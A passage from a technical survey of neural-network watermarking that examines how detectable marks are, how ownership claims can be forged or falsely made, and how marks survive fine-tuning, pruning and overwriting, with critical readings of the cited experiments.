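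Some of the damage may also appear only when someone adapts the model to a new task. Jiang and colleagues tested this for ArmSSL, their scheme for marking encoders. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers that other developers can use to build classifiers. In one test, the mark lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points on the kind of images the encoder had trained on, but by 3.2 points on reading house numbers.

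Another encoder classified house numbers with 63.9% accuracy when watermarked and 51.4% when not. The watermark seems unlikely to have caused this gain, so some other difference between the two models was probably responsible. Repeating the training several times for each kind of model would help test this.

Jiang and colleagues also found that marked encoders given further training on the new task often outscored unmarked ones, which appear to have had no such training. The result shows that further training helps, but not whether the mark makes that training less effective. To find out, the owner would have to give both encoders the same further training.

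### Finding a mark in the weights

Wang and Kerschbaum define stealth, which they call covertness, using a game. Someone trains an unmarked model and a marked one, then gives an algorithm one of the two, chosen by coin toss. The mark is covert if no efficient algorithm can correctly guess which model it received much more than half the time.

The 2017 scheme by Uchida and colleagues fails this test. *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (Wang and Kerschbaum, 2019) showed that the mark changes the statistical distribution of the weights enough to reveal both its presence and its length, even though the marked weights look much like ordinary ones to the eye. A thief can use that information to overwrite the mark.

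A rough calculation shows why. The scheme's extra loss term moves the averaged weights only along the rows of the secret matrix X. By the end of training, it has added

Σ_j a_j X_ji

to weight i, where a_j is the total push for bit j. The entries of X are random, with mean 0 and variance 1, so the added amounts have mean 0 and variance Σ_j a_j². For N bits that each need a push of about a, the standard deviation is a√N. The mark therefore widens the spread of the weights, and a message four times as long widens it about twice as much. (The ordinary loss also acts on the same weights, so the real relationship is less exact.)

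The training algorithm can make the mark easier to detect. Li and colleagues describe a study that found that Adam, a popular algorithm, dramatically changes the histogram of the weights when an owner uses it to embed this kind of mark. Adam rescales the steps for each weight separately, so even weights that the mark would otherwise barely affect can change a lot.

A thief can use a property inference attack to detect a mark without knowing what trace it leaves. The thief trains many marked and unmarked models, then trains a classifier to tell them apart by their weights. Wang and Kerschbaum (2021) used 1,024 models of each kind to train the classifier and 100 more of each to test it. They assumed a well-informed thief who knows the training data, the network's structure and which layer holds the mark, but not the part of the key that reads the message.

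On networks that recognise handwritten digits, the classifier detected Uchida's watermarks with more than 95% accuracy and DeepSigns watermarks with more than 90%. DeepSigns changed the distribution of weights the least but was still detectable, so a weight histogram that looks normal is poor evidence that a watermark is hard to detect.

RIGA hides the mark by training against a classifier of this kind.

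1. The owner trains a collection of unmarked networks (500 for each task in the paper) and takes from each the layer that will carry the mark.
2. A detector network learns to give high scores to those weights and low scores to the current weights of the marked network. It receives the weights in sorted order, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary.
3. The marked network takes a training step that lowers E₀ + λ₁E_wm − λ₂ log D(w). E₀ is the ordinary loss, E_wm measures errors in the message, and D(w) is the detector's score for the marked weights. The last term rewards weights that the detector mistakes for unmarked ones.
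4. The owner alternates between steps 2 and 3 until the detector can barely separate the two kinds.

Wang and Kerschbaum set λ₁ to 0.01 and λ₂ to 0.1. They then repeated the attack with new classifiers trained on models that had been through the hiding step, and the classifiers' accuracy rarely rose above 60%. The step also worked when they added it to Uchida's scheme and DeepSigns, and results were similar for faces and food reviews.

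With 200 test models, a detector that guesses at random would score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time. An accuracy of 60% therefore suggests that the watermark leaves a faint trace, though such a detector would be of little use to a thief with one model to examine.

The main drawback is the cost of training the 500 unmarked networks. The owner of a digit classifier can afford it, but an owner who spends millions of dollars on one model can't train hundreds more to hide its mark. The attack is just as expensive, and a thief who could train 1,024 good unmarked models would have no reason to steal one. For large models, a more realistic threat is cheaper tests that compare a suspicious layer with its neighbours or with a few public models.

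In a newer approach, *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, Yao, Song and Jin (2025) keep the mark's location secret by assuming that the thief knows which layer carries it but not which weights. The owner feeds a secret key into a hash function, which returns a random-looking string of bits that serves as both message and filter. The owner matches the string to the layer's weights, repeating it as needed, and selects the weights matched with a 1. Each further round filters the selected weights in the same way. The owner then averages the remaining weights in groups and trains the network so that these averages encode the message.

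Each round of filtering keeps about half the weights. A thief who filters the layer with a different key will, on average, select half of the owner's chosen weights after one round, a quarter after two and a sixteenth after four. This makes the mark harder to target but doesn't prove that it is undetectable. Marking fewer weights should leave a fainter trace in the layer as a whole, and a property inference attack would test whether that trace can still be detected.

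### Searching for a planted trigger

Black-box marks leave a different kind of evidence, because a network with a backdoor has a shortcut to a particular class. For each class, Neural Cleanse, a tool for finding and removing backdoors, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign almost any image to that class. Getting pictures of dogs, ships and birds classified as "lorry" normally takes a large change to the images. If the owner has trained the network to classify any image with a small stamp as "lorry", a small change is enough, and that class stands out from the rest.

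This search is designed to find marks that use one pattern and one label. A hundred unrelated images with random labels should be much harder to find, since they share neither a pattern nor a label. Lukas and colleagues studied Neural Cleanse as a way to remove marks, so their results don't show how reliably it detects them.

Jiang and colleagues used two related tools to measure how detectable watermarks are in encoders, comparing ArmSSL with two earlier schemes, SSL-WM and SSLGuard. DECREE searches for a small pattern that makes the representations of different images nearly identical. MM-BD examines a classifier built on the encoder and checks whether the score for one class can rise unusually far above the others.

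| Tool | Scheme | Marked models flagged | Unmarked models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | SSL-WM | 64 of 64 | 1 of 64 |
| DECREE | SSLGuard | 64 of 64 | 1 of 64 |
| DECREE | ArmSSL | 8 of 64 | 2 of 64 |
| MM-BD | SSL-WM | 64 of 64 on all four tasks | None |
| MM-BD | ArmSSL | 0 to 4 of 64, depending on the task | None |

The earlier schemes were easy to detect because they gave all trigger images almost the same representation. The representations of trigger images had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means they point in the same direction), compared with 0.85 for ordinary images of the same class. ArmSSL instead spreads the representations of its trigger images among those of several ordinary classes. To verify the mark, the owner checks whether adding the trigger to an image changes the model's output by an unusual amount.

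This is good evidence that ArmSSL escapes two existing tools, but weaker evidence that nobody can detect it. Both tools look for triggers that lead to a single point or class, and ArmSSL's trigger is designed not to do that. A thief who knew the method could instead search for a pattern that drives images of one class far from their usual representations. Jiang and colleagues tested attackers who knew parts of the method, and one who knew all of it, including the trigger, but those attackers tried to remove the mark rather than detect it.

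The results also depend on a fixed cut-off. MM-BD flags a model whose p-value is below 0.05. If every ArmSSL model had scored 0.06 and every unmarked one 0.5, the table would show no detections, even though a different cut-off would separate the two groups perfectly. Publishing the scores would let readers check for this.

### Recognising the owner's queries

A suspect who runs a stolen model as a service can leave the mark in place and watch for the owner's test queries. Hitaj and Mancini (2018), in *Have You Stolen My Model?*, built a filter to detect them. It passes each incoming image through the stolen network without its last layer, then feeds the result to a small classifier that sorts ordinary photographs from likely triggers. Training the classifier on photographs and abstract images took less than two minutes on a laptop. The service answers ordinary queries with the stolen model's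 output and likely triggers with a random label, because a refusal might make the owner suspicious.

The filter was between 93% and 96% accurate on five ImageNet networks. Hitaj and Mancini concluded that fewer than 10% of triggers would get through, too few to alarm the owner. For networks with 1,000 classes, that conclusion is wrong if the owner sets the threshold as the previous section describes. If the filter misses 7% of triggers, about seven out of 100 will get the chosen label. Five matches are enough for a false-match rate below one in a million, and the owner would get at least five about 84% of the time.

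The filter is far more effective for a network with ten classes. About nine of the random labels would match by chance, bringing the expected total to 16 matches, but the owner needs 28. An owner who expects filtering should use more triggers, or triggers that look like normal queries.

Filtering also makes the suspect's service less accurate. If the filter wrongly flags 7% of ordinary photographs, the service gives random answers for them, and an ImageNet service that was 75% accurate loses about five points of accuracy. The owner can also detect random answers by sending each trigger twice, since a genuine answer stays the same while a random one usually changes. The suspect could prevent this by always giving the same false label to the same image.

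Hitaj and Mancini also tried an attack that needs no filter. The thief steals several models that do the same task, sends every query to all of them and returns the most common answer. Each model carries a different owner's mark, so the other models usually outvote an owner's model on that owner's triggers. In tests on digit classifiers with ten triggers each, the attack returned the owner's chosen labels for at most 25.5% of triggers on average with seven stolen models, and 34% with three.

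With only ten triggers, these scores don't prove ownership, because the owner would need eight matches to bring the false-match rate below one in a million. With 100 triggers and the same 34% match rate, the owner would reach the required 28 matches about 91% of the time. Against seven models, an owner with 200 triggers would succeed about 89% of the time. If the match rate stays the same with more triggers, as these estimates assume, the attack works mainly against owners who use too few.

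Services that accept text can screen it as well. *Cert-LAS* includes a test of two marks for image generators, WatermarkDM and SleeperMark, that respond to unusual words in a prompt. A small language model, GPT-2 medium, measures how surprising each word is in its context and how surprising it would be without any context. A high ratio between the two suggests a trigger. The service then generates several images from the full prompt and several from the prompt without the suspect word, and compares how much the images vary within each group:

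S_out = |M(p⁺) − M(p⁻)| / M(p⁻)

M is the average difference between images generated from the same prompt, p⁺ is the full prompt, and p⁻ is the prompt without the suspected trigger. If the suspected trigger pushes the model towards one fixed picture, the images from p⁺ will be much more alike than those from p⁻, and the score will be high. The test exposed the triggers of both schemes. The second step multiplies the computation needed to answer a query, but the service needs to run it only for the few prompts that look suspicious.

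### Setting up a stealth test

The definition of stealth covers every efficient detector, and no experiment can try them all. A convincing test therefore needs a strong detector, built by someone who knows everything about the scheme except the key. It should be trained on models marked with other keys, because a thief won't know the owner's key. If the detector is an existing tool for finding backdoors, the tester should first adapt it to the scheme.

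The unmarked models need the same structure, training data and amount of training as the marked ones. If the owner embeds the mark by retraining a finished model, the unmarked models should go through the same retraining without the mark. Otherwise the detector may learn to recognise the retraining, and the test will make the mark look easier to find than it is.

The number of test models limits how small a trace the test can rule out. With n models, half of them marked, guessing gives an accuracy within about 98/√n percentage points of 50% in 95% of tests. That is 9 points for 128 models, 7 for 200 and 3 for 1,000. The test models must be separate from those used to train the detector.

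The report should give the shares of marked and unmarked models that the detector flagged at several cut-offs, because an accuracy of 50% could come from a detector that guesses or from one that never flags anything. For a filter on incoming queries, the report should give the share of triggers caught, the share of ordinary queries wrongly blocked, and whether the remaining triggers still produce enough matches to reach the owner's threshold.

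## Testing resistance to forged ownership claims

A thief who can't find or remove the owner's mark can still dispute who owns the model. The thief can forge a key by working out one that fits the unaltered model, or add a second mark to a stolen copy and claim that the new mark was there first. A dishonest claimant can also prepare a key that will match models other people train independently, then falsely accuse one of them of copying.

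Researchers call forging keys, and sometimes adding marks, an ambiguity attack, because it leaves the judge with two claimants whose keys both match. A low false-match rate does not protect against any of these frauds.

### Solving for a key

The 2017 scheme by Uchida and colleagues is easy to cheat. Anyone who has the weights can choose a message, draw a random matrix and reverse the sign of every row that gives the wrong bit. Take the trained weights from the earlier worked example, from which the owner's key reads the message 1, 0:

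w = (0.151, −0.281, 0.251, 0.281)

Suppose a forger wants the message 0, 1 and draws the rows (1, 1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1). The projections are −0.10 and −0.40, which give the bits 0, 0. Flipping the signs of the second row changes its projection to 0.40, so the forged key now gives 0, 1. The forger hasn't changed the weights, so the owner's key still works too.

A suspicious judge might check how far the projections lie from zero, because training pushes the owner's projections well clear of it. The forger can imitate this by replacing each row X_j with

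X_j + c_j w / ‖w‖²

which moves that row's projection by exactly c_j. With 576 averaged weights, moving a projection by five times its usual spread changes a typical entry of the matrix by only about 0.2, while the entries themselves have a standard deviation of 1.

Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, carried out this attack by freezing the weights of a marked CIFAR-10 classifier and training the matrix. Forging a 256-bit key took about 50 seconds, or 2.5% of the time needed to train the classifier, and required no training data. The forged matrix recovered every bit correctly and was hard to tell from the genuine one. Both matrices still recovered every bit after the team retrained the classifier for other tasks.

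They also forged trigger sets for the scheme by Adi and colleagues. They gave ordinary images random labels, then added faint noise to each image and adjusted it until the frozen network gave the assigned label. This took about 100 seconds and worked for every image. After retraining for CIFAR-100, the network still gave the assigned labels for 27.8% of the forged triggers and 25.0% of the genuine ones. A judge therefore can't identify the real owner by comparing how well each party's triggers survive retraining.

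According to Fan and colleagues, the problem arises because the network performs its ordinary task equally well whichever key someone presents. A forger can therefore search for a key without worrying about the network's performance. They conclude that forging is always possible under this condition, but their argument assumes that the judge will accept a key made after the forger saw the model. Adi and colleagues had already ruled out such keys.

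### Two security games

Adi and colleagues define resistance to fraud through two games that an attacker A should almost never win. In both, MModel() trains a model M, generates a marking key mk and a verification key vk, and embeds the mark to produce M̂. The game for non-trivial ownership is:

1. (mk′, vk′) ← A()
2. (M, M̂, mk, vk) ← MModel()
3. A wins if Verify(mk′, vk′, M̂) = 1

The attacker has to produce a complete pair of keys before the model exists, and wins if they match it anyway. The game for unforgeability reverses the order:

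1. (M, M̂, mk, vk) ← MModel()
2. (M′, mk′) ← A(O^f, M̂, vk)
3. A wins if Verify(mk′, vk, M′) = 1

In this test, the attacker sees the marked model and the owner's verification key, and can look up correct labels through O^f. The attacker wins by finding a marking key that passes against the owner's verification key on a model of the attacker's choice. A scheme is secure if every efficient attacker's chance of winning is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the keys get longer.

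Neither game covers an attacker who sees the model first and then invents both keys, as Fan and colleagues did. Adi and colleagues exclude that attack with a rule outside the games, which requires the verification key to be public before anyone uses it to verify a model.

Their proof of non-trivial ownership also depends on two assumptions about how networks behave. The first, about random labels for meaningless images, is doubtful. The second is that the network's average accuracy applies to whichever meaningful images the attacker picks. False accusers break this assumption by looking for images that many networks get wrong in the same way.

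### Commitments and dates

The verification key in this scheme is a set of cryptographic commitments. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. To commit to a value x, the owner draws a random string r and publishes

c = Com(x, r)

Later the owner reveals x and r, and anyone can check that Open(c, x, r) = 1. The commitment is hiding if nobody can learn anything about x from c, and binding if the owner can't find a different value that also opens c. A hash function can be used to build one. The random string r matters because there are only ten possible labels, and without r anyone could hash them all and see which one matched.

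Adi and colleagues commit to every trigger and every label separately, so the owner can reveal some and keep the rest secret. They suggest publishing the commitments on a time-stamped bulletin board such as a blockchain. The owner should do this before releasing the model, because by the time a dispute begins, a thief may already have forged a key and published a commitment to it.

Opening the commitments reveals the triggers, so the basic scheme needs either a judge who keeps them confidential or an owner who embeds several trigger sets and reveals one per dispute.

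Adi and colleagues also outline a check that the owner could repeat in public any number of times. It uses a zero-knowledge argument, a protocol that convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The owner would show that the model gives the committed labels for the committed triggers, without disclosing either the triggers or the labels.

However, the verifier also has to know that the sealed labels are wrong, since any accurate model would match correct labels. The owner therefore commits to more triggers than necessary, and the verifier tosses a coin for each to decide whether the owner must open it. If k of the triggers secretly have correct labels, the chance that none of them is opened is 1 in 2^k, or about one in a million for k = 20. The owner gives up about half the triggers this way. In 2018 the team left an efficient version of the zero-knowledge argument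 as an open problem.

### Passports

Fan and colleagues tried to prevent forgery without relying on dates, by designing a network that works well only with the right key. Many image networks have normalisation layers, which multiply the output of each filter by a learned scale γ and add a learned shift β. In a passport layer, the network instead calculates these numbers from the layer's weights W and a secret key, the passport P:

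γ = Avg(W ∗ P_γ) and β = Avg(W ∗ P_β)

Here ∗ is the convolution that the layer normally applies to images, and Avg averages the result. The network trains with the genuine passport. A wrong passport gives the wrong scales and shifts, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to about 10%, no better than guessing.

The signs of the scales also carry a message. During training, an extra term in the loss pushes each scale γ_i towards the sign b_i (1 or −1) that the owner has chosen:

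R = Σ_i max(γ₀ − γ_i b_i, 0)

With γ₀ = 0.1, a scale adds nothing to the loss once it has the right sign and a size of at least 0.1.

The owner can distribute the passport with the model, but running the model then takes about 10% more computation and every user has to guard the passport. In a second version, the owner trains the network both with and without the passport layers. Users get the network without these layers, and the owner adds them only to prove ownership. A third version also includes a trigger set for checking ownership remotely.

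The defence depends on no other passport working. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, showed that many others work. (This is a different Chen from the one who developed BlackMarks.) Fan and colleagues had relied on scales rarely changing sign during training. The attack passes all of a layer's scales through a small two-layer network, which can flip their signs more easily. The attacker keeps the stolen convolutional weights fixed and trains only the scales, the shifts and the small network.

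The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10. Two unrelated messages would differ in about half their bits.

| Network | Attacker's data | Accuracy with genuine passport | Accuracy after attack | Message bits that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 5 passport layers | 5,000 of the owner's training images | 88.88% | 88.20% | 80.30% |
| ResNet-18, 18 passport layers | 5,000 of the owner's training images | 94.81% | 92.11% | 46.79% |
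| ResNet-18, 10 passport layers | 10,000 other images | 93.12% | 92.17% | 91.77% |
| ResNet-18, 10 passport layers | 2,000 other images | 93.12% | 85.67% | 93.44% |

The attack is less effective on harder tasks. On Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories, accuracy fell from 55.43% to 47.85% with ten passport layers. The attacker also didn't choose the new message in these tests, so a judge could still object if the message had no connection with the attacker's name.

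That objection wouldn't help with the older schemes. When Chen and colleagues adapted the attack to Uchida's scheme and DeepSigns, they chose a message in advance and embedded all of it, and accuracy fell by 0.34 and 0.15 percentage points. Passports make forgery take more work, because the forger needs some data and training, but the owner still needs a dated commitment to show whose key came first.

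### Accusing an independent model

A dated commitment defeats a forger who starts from the owner's finished model, but not an accuser who commits to a key before the victim's model exists. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, showed how to prepare such a key.

In one verification procedure, a judge checks that the accuser's own model matches the triggers, that the suspect model matches them, that the commitment is valid, and that it is older than any commitment by the suspect. The commitment covers the accuser's name and model as well as the triggers and labels.

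The accuser cheats in choosing the triggers. Instead of training a mark into a model, the accuser trains an ordinary one and uses adversarial examples that fool it. These often transfer, meaning that they also fool networks the accuser has never seen. To improve the odds, the accuser trains several more models and looks for an image x̂ that raises the loss on all of them:

L(F_A(x̂), y) + Σ_F β_F L(F(x̂), y)

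F_A is the accuser's model, y is the correct label, and β_F is the weight of each other model F. The accuser takes 100 small steps in the direction that raises this sum, while limiting how much any pixel can change. For schemes that require a particular wrong label, the accuser replaces y with that label and lowers the sum instead.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack with sets of 100 triggers. In the hardest CIFAR-10 test, the accuser and the victim trained different kinds of network on separate halves of the data. The table compares the victim's scores with two thresholds. The judge sets the middle threshold by averaging the scores of independent models and known copies. The strict threshold is the lowest score of any known copy.

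| Scheme | Middle threshold | Strict threshold | Innocent model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images (Adi and colleagues) | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% |
| Entangled marks | 32.9% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
| Blind watermark, with triggers that look like ordinary images | 61.5% | 100% | 94.3% |
| DAWN, which plants triggers in answers to customers | 38.5% | 76.0% | 69.3% |
| A fingerprint made from adversarial examples | 57.5% | 87.0% | 94.3% |

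Every false claim passed the middle threshold. Only the blind watermark and DAWN withstood the attack at the strict threshold. A threshold of 100% lets a real thief escape by changing a single answer. The attack also passed the middle threshold for all five schemes on ten ImageNet classes, and it defeated dataset inference, which tests whether a suspect trained on the owner's data.

The attack takes little computation. On CIFAR-10, with one graphics processor, training the ten extra models took about three hours and making the triggers took 14 minutes. An accuser whose model had only 75.0% accuracy could still pass the middle thresholds against a victim whose model had 86.3%.

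The team also attacked Amazon's Rekognition service, which analyses faces, without knowing its structure or training data. Rekognition matched about 68% of the triggers for all five schemes, above both thresholds for each. But this task had only two possible labels, so random guessing would match about half the triggers. If the threshold were set for a false-match rate of one in a million, the claim would need 74 matches out of 100 and would fail. With ten classes, the same rate requires only 28 matches, which is too few to stop the attack.

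The accuser does need data similar to the victim's. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may protect models trained on rare or private data. It offers little protection to a developer who trains on public photographs.

### Checking how the triggers were made

Liu and colleagues' most practical defence is for the judge to train several independent models and run the accuser's triggers on them. If the triggers are honest and their labels random, the models' outputs should match those labels only as often as expected by chance. If the judge's models also appear to be copies, the triggers are fraudulent. An accuser who makes repeated claims might learn enough about the judge's models to evade this check, so the judge should limit repeat claims or charge for them.

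The check also depends on when the accuser commits. An accuser who can query the victim's model first can search for images that fool that model but not the judge's. Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a dated commitment when they wrote. Developers who never intend to accuse anyone would still benefit from publishing one, because it would defeat any accuser who commits later.

Alternatively, the judge could choose the triggers and labels and give them to the owner before training. The accuser then couldn't tamper with them, but every owner would have to involve the judge for every model, even though few models end up in a dispute. This also doesn't work for DAWN, whose triggers come from customers' queries.

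A cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the prescribed steps would not be enough to validate a watermark claim, because the accuser can pick adversarial images at the start and follow every later step honestly.

Potential victims can train their models to resist adversarial examples. In one test, this cut the false claim's score from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. Such training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, and a score of 32.5% would still pass the middle threshold for Adi's scheme.

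### Deriving triggers from a hash chain

Forged keys and false accusations both depend on the freedom to adjust a key until it fits. Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ChainMarks*, remove that freedom by calculating the triggers with a hash function F. The owner picks a secret seed K and computes

B_L = F(K), then B_(i−1) = F(B_i) for i = L, …, 2

Each B_i is a trigger image that looks like random noise. The trigger labels are the digits of the owner's digital signature, written as a number in base C, where C is the number of classes. With ten classes, each decimal digit is the label for one trigger. The owner trains the network on these image-label pairs along with ordinary images.

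A forger can adjust noise images until the network gives the right labels, but the adjusted images are no longer hashes of one another. Training can't restore the chain, because a hash function has no gradient to follow. Choi and colleagues found that the forging attack worked on Adi's scheme and the three schemes by Zhang and colleagues, but not on ChainMarks. They didn't test the attack by Liu and colleagues, but ChainMarks should block it too, because an accuser can't shape the triggers.

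The chain lets the owner reveal triggers a few at a time. Since B₁ is the hash of B₂, someone who has seen B₁ to B₂₀ can check that they form a chain but can't work out B₂₁. If the owner hands over the seed instead, the verifier can calculate every trigger, so the verifier must be trustworthy.

A forger can still guess seeds and signatures, so the scheme's security depends on how many matches it requires. Choi and colleagues calculate that 14 matches out of 100 are enough on CIFAR-10, with about a 2 in a trillion chance of success by guessing. That estimate is far too low, because they also found that networks classify noise very unevenly. Out of ten million random inputs, 99.6% were assigned to one class and none to five others. Such a network will match nearly every trigger labelled with the dominant class. The calculation assumes that a signature contains that class's digit ten times in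 100, but about one random signature in eight contains it at least 14 times and would pass with almost any seed.

The threshold of 28 from the earlier section is safer against a single attempt, but a forger who can make millions of attempts could meet it. To measure how uneven a network's answers were, Choi and colleagues ran more than 500 million random inputs through it, enough to try over five million seeds. A forger with that much computing power could expect to reach 28 matches once or twice. Requiring 65 matches would reduce the chance per attempt to below 1 in 2^128, making guessing impractical. An undamaged ChainMarks model would still pass, since it matches all 100.

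Ngo and colleagues use triggers that carry a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can produce. A circuit separate from the network checks the signature before giving the chosen answer. Their proof covers attackers who can only query the model. A thief with the model's files could remove the mark by removing the circuit.

### Deriving the message from the key

NeuralMark, by Yao and colleagues, applies the same idea to marks in the weights. It uses a hashed key as both the message and the filter that selects weights. The verifier checks that enough bits match and that the message is the hash of the secret matrix K. If a forger reverses a row of K to correct one bit, about half the message bits change, and so do the selected weights. An owner can add a name or other text to the hash's input to tie the message to an identity.

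If the hash function's outputs are uniformly random, a forged key matches each bit with probability one half, and the binomial formula for chance matches gives the probability that the key passes.

Yao and colleagues set the threshold at 226 of 256 bits (88.28%) and put the chance of forgery below 1 in 2^128. The formula gives about 1 in 2^126, and the threshold would have to be 227 bits to support their figure. Either probability is far too small for a forger to succeed by guessing.

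Their experiment adds little to this calculation. They tried ten random forgeries on each of two marked networks. The forgeries matched 48.6% and 49.4% of the bits on average, while forged keys for Uchida's scheme matched 100%. Ten random guesses per network couldn't have revealed a weakness that a cleverer attacker might exploit, so the case for NeuralMark, published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, depends on the strength of the hash function.

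### Two marks in one model

Hash functions don't prevent a thief from adding a mark. The thief can pick a new seed or matrix, calculate the triggers or message correctly, and train them into the stolen copy. Both parties then hold valid keys, and the commitment with the earlier date decides the dispute.

Yao and colleagues suggest another way to settle an ownership dispute. Each party gives the judge a version of the model, and the judge tests both keys on both versions. The owner still has the original, which carries only the owner's mark, while the thief's version carries both. If the thief has erased the owner's mark (the subject of the next section), each version carries only one mark and the test is inconclusive. The test also fails if the scheme allows forged keys, because a thief could forge one that matches the owner's original.

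Further training might also show which mark is older. Adi and colleagues trained a second set of 100 triggers into a network that had carried its first set from the start of training. When they retrained the network, the first set survived and accuracy on the second fell sharply. But an owner who marks a finished network has no such advantage over a thief. The triggers forged by Fan and colleagues also survived retraining slightly better than the genuine ones, so a judge should treat this kind of evidence as weak.

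### The order of checks for a judge

A judge should start with the checks that reveal nothing to the suspect, because a remote test exposes the triggers.

1. **Compare the dates.** The claimant's commitment should be older than the suspect model and any commitment by the suspect. If the claimant committed only after gaining access to the suspect model, a matching key proves nothing.
2. **Open the commitment.** The judge confirms that it covers this claimant, this model and this key. If the scheme derives triggers or messages from a hash function, the judge recalculates them.
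3. **Test the claimant's own model.** For a mark trained into the model, the committed version should carry it.
4. **Inspect the labels.** The judge discards any trigger whose label is correct, unless the scheme uses correct labels by design. In that case the next check matters even more.
5. **Test independent models.** The judge runs the key on several models trained for the same task on similar data, and rejects the claim if they match too.
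6. **Test the suspect model.** The judge applies a threshold fixed in advance that allows for the number of keys and models the claimant tried.
7. **Examine any rival key.** If the suspect also claims to have marked the model, the suspect's key has to pass the same checks. If both keys pass, the older commitment wins.

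## Testing survival under fine-tuning, pruning and overwriting

A thief who has a model's weights can try to remove the mark instead of disputing who owns the model. Honest customers can also damage a mark by adapting a model to their own data or shrinking it to run on a phone. A robustness test makes such changes to a marked model, then measures how much of the mark is left and how well the model still does its task.

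### When removal counts

An attack succeeds if the mark's score falls below the decision threshold while the model stays useful. Lukas and colleagues let the model lose up to five percentage points of accuracy. *Neural Dehydration* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) lets it lose a tenth of its accuracy, which is 9.4 points for a model that starts at 94%. Whether an attack counts as successful can therefore depend on which limit is used.

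A stricter threshold makes a mark easier to remove. Lukas and colleagues used a lenient false-match rate of 5%, so every mark they counted as removed would also fail a stricter test.

Testers must also specify what the attacker has and knows. In most tests in this section, the attacker has the weights but not the secret key. Lukas and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows which scheme the owner used, and they distinguish three kinds of data the attacker might have: images similar to the owner's, with correct labels for at most a third of them; similar images without labels; and labelled images of other things.

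Researchers differ on how much computing time to allow an attacker. Adi and colleagues limit it in their definition of an unremovable mark. Lukas and colleagues set no limit but time each attack, calling it fast if it takes under a quarter of the original training time and slow if it takes over three quarters. They point out that training their ImageNet classifier from scratch cost only about $43 on a rented processor, so computing costs would hardly deter a thief. That argument doesn't apply to a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, for which the attack's share of the original training cost is the more useful figure.

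### The changes and what they test

Fine-tuning means training a finished network further, usually on new data. Adi and colleagues tested four kinds:

- **Fine-tuning the last layer:** only the weights of the output layer change.
- **Fine-tuning all layers:** every weight can change.
- **Retraining the last layer:** the attacker replaces the output layer with random weights and trains only that layer.
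- **Retraining all layers:** the attacker replaces the output layer with random weights and then trains the whole network.

Changing only the last layer can't affect a mark in the weights of an earlier layer, so it tests only marks in the model's answers. Retraining all layers is the harshest of the four fine-tuning methods, because the output layer starts with random weights and its errors cause large changes throughout the network.

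Pruning sets some weights to zero, often the smallest. It tests whether the mark depends on weights that are unnecessary for the ordinary task. Lu and colleagues pruned CIFAR-10 classifiers without retraining them. This removed a noise-trigger mark and lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, but a mark made with a stamped pattern survived even after accuracy had fallen by 12 points. A variant called fine-pruning removes neurons that ordinary images seldom activate, which are likely places for a backdoor, and then fine-tunes the network to restore its accuracy.

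Quantisation, which the leaked Mistral file had undergone, rounds the weights. It should do little harm to the 2017 scheme by Uchida and colleagues, because each projection adds up 576 averages taken over 64 filters, and most of the rounding errors cancel out. Storing weights between −1 and 1 in four bits, for example, allows 16 values spaced 0.125 apart. Independent rounding errors would then typically shift a projection by about 0.11, while the trained projections in the original experiment were typically seven or more away from zero. No such simple calculation exists for a trigger set, so an owner has to quantise the model and query it.

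Overwriting embeds a second mark with the same scheme and a new key, to test whether the network can hold both marks or the new one displaces the old. *On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* reports that four earlier trigger schemes still matched between 68% and 85% of their labels after overwriting.

Backdoor removal specifically targets trigger sets. The attacker uses a tool such as Neural Cleanse to find a suspicious pattern, then trains the network to ignore it. This tests whether someone without the key can reconstruct a good enough substitute.

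### Marks trained in from the start

Adi and colleagues let the attacker use as many training images and passes over the data as the owner had. Networks trained on the 100 abstract images from the start kept roughly the same score on them under all four kinds of fine-tuning. Networks marked after ordinary training never did better and sometimes did much worse. The largest drop came when the attacker retrained all layers of a CIFAR-100 classifier.

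The team also adapted networks marked from the start to other collections of photographs, including STL-10, which has ten classes.

| Original task | Further training on | Trigger labels kept |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 62% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 24% |

Even the lowest score is far above the five matches that an owner needs with 1,000 classes. But an adapted network has a new output layer with different labels. Adi and colleagues had to put the original layer back before checking the mark, which an owner can't do with only query access to the suspect model.

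Adi and colleagues suggest that marks trained in from the start lasted longer because the network may store these triggers in much the same way as its ordinary training data. They noticed that after someone added a second set of triggers, fine-tuning even improved the score on the original set. A plausible mechanism is that a network marked from the start learns the triggers while its internal features are still forming, so many of the same weights serve both tasks. Adding triggers to a finished network requires only small late adjustments, which further training can easily reverse. The experiments fit this account but don't test it directly.

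The attacks were also milder than they sound, because the team fine-tuned each network at the last learning rate of its original training. For the two CIFAR datasets, this was a hundredth of the starting rate. A low learning rate changes the weights slowly, however many images the attacker has.

Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* that an attacker could completely remove backdoor-based watermarks without access to the triggers or the owner's training data. One of their attacks trains a new network on the marked model's answers. A faster one uses a strong penalty to push the marked model's weights far from their original values, which lowers accuracy, and then fine-tunes the network to recover it.

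### Eleven schemes under the same tests

Until 2021, most developers had tested their own scheme against a few attacks they chose themselves. Lukas and colleagues surveyed 29 methods that might remove a mark, then tested eleven schemes in the same way on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Some of the methods were known attacks, others were ordinary techniques, such as label smoothing, that nobody had tried against watermarks, and a few were new attacks designed for particular schemes.

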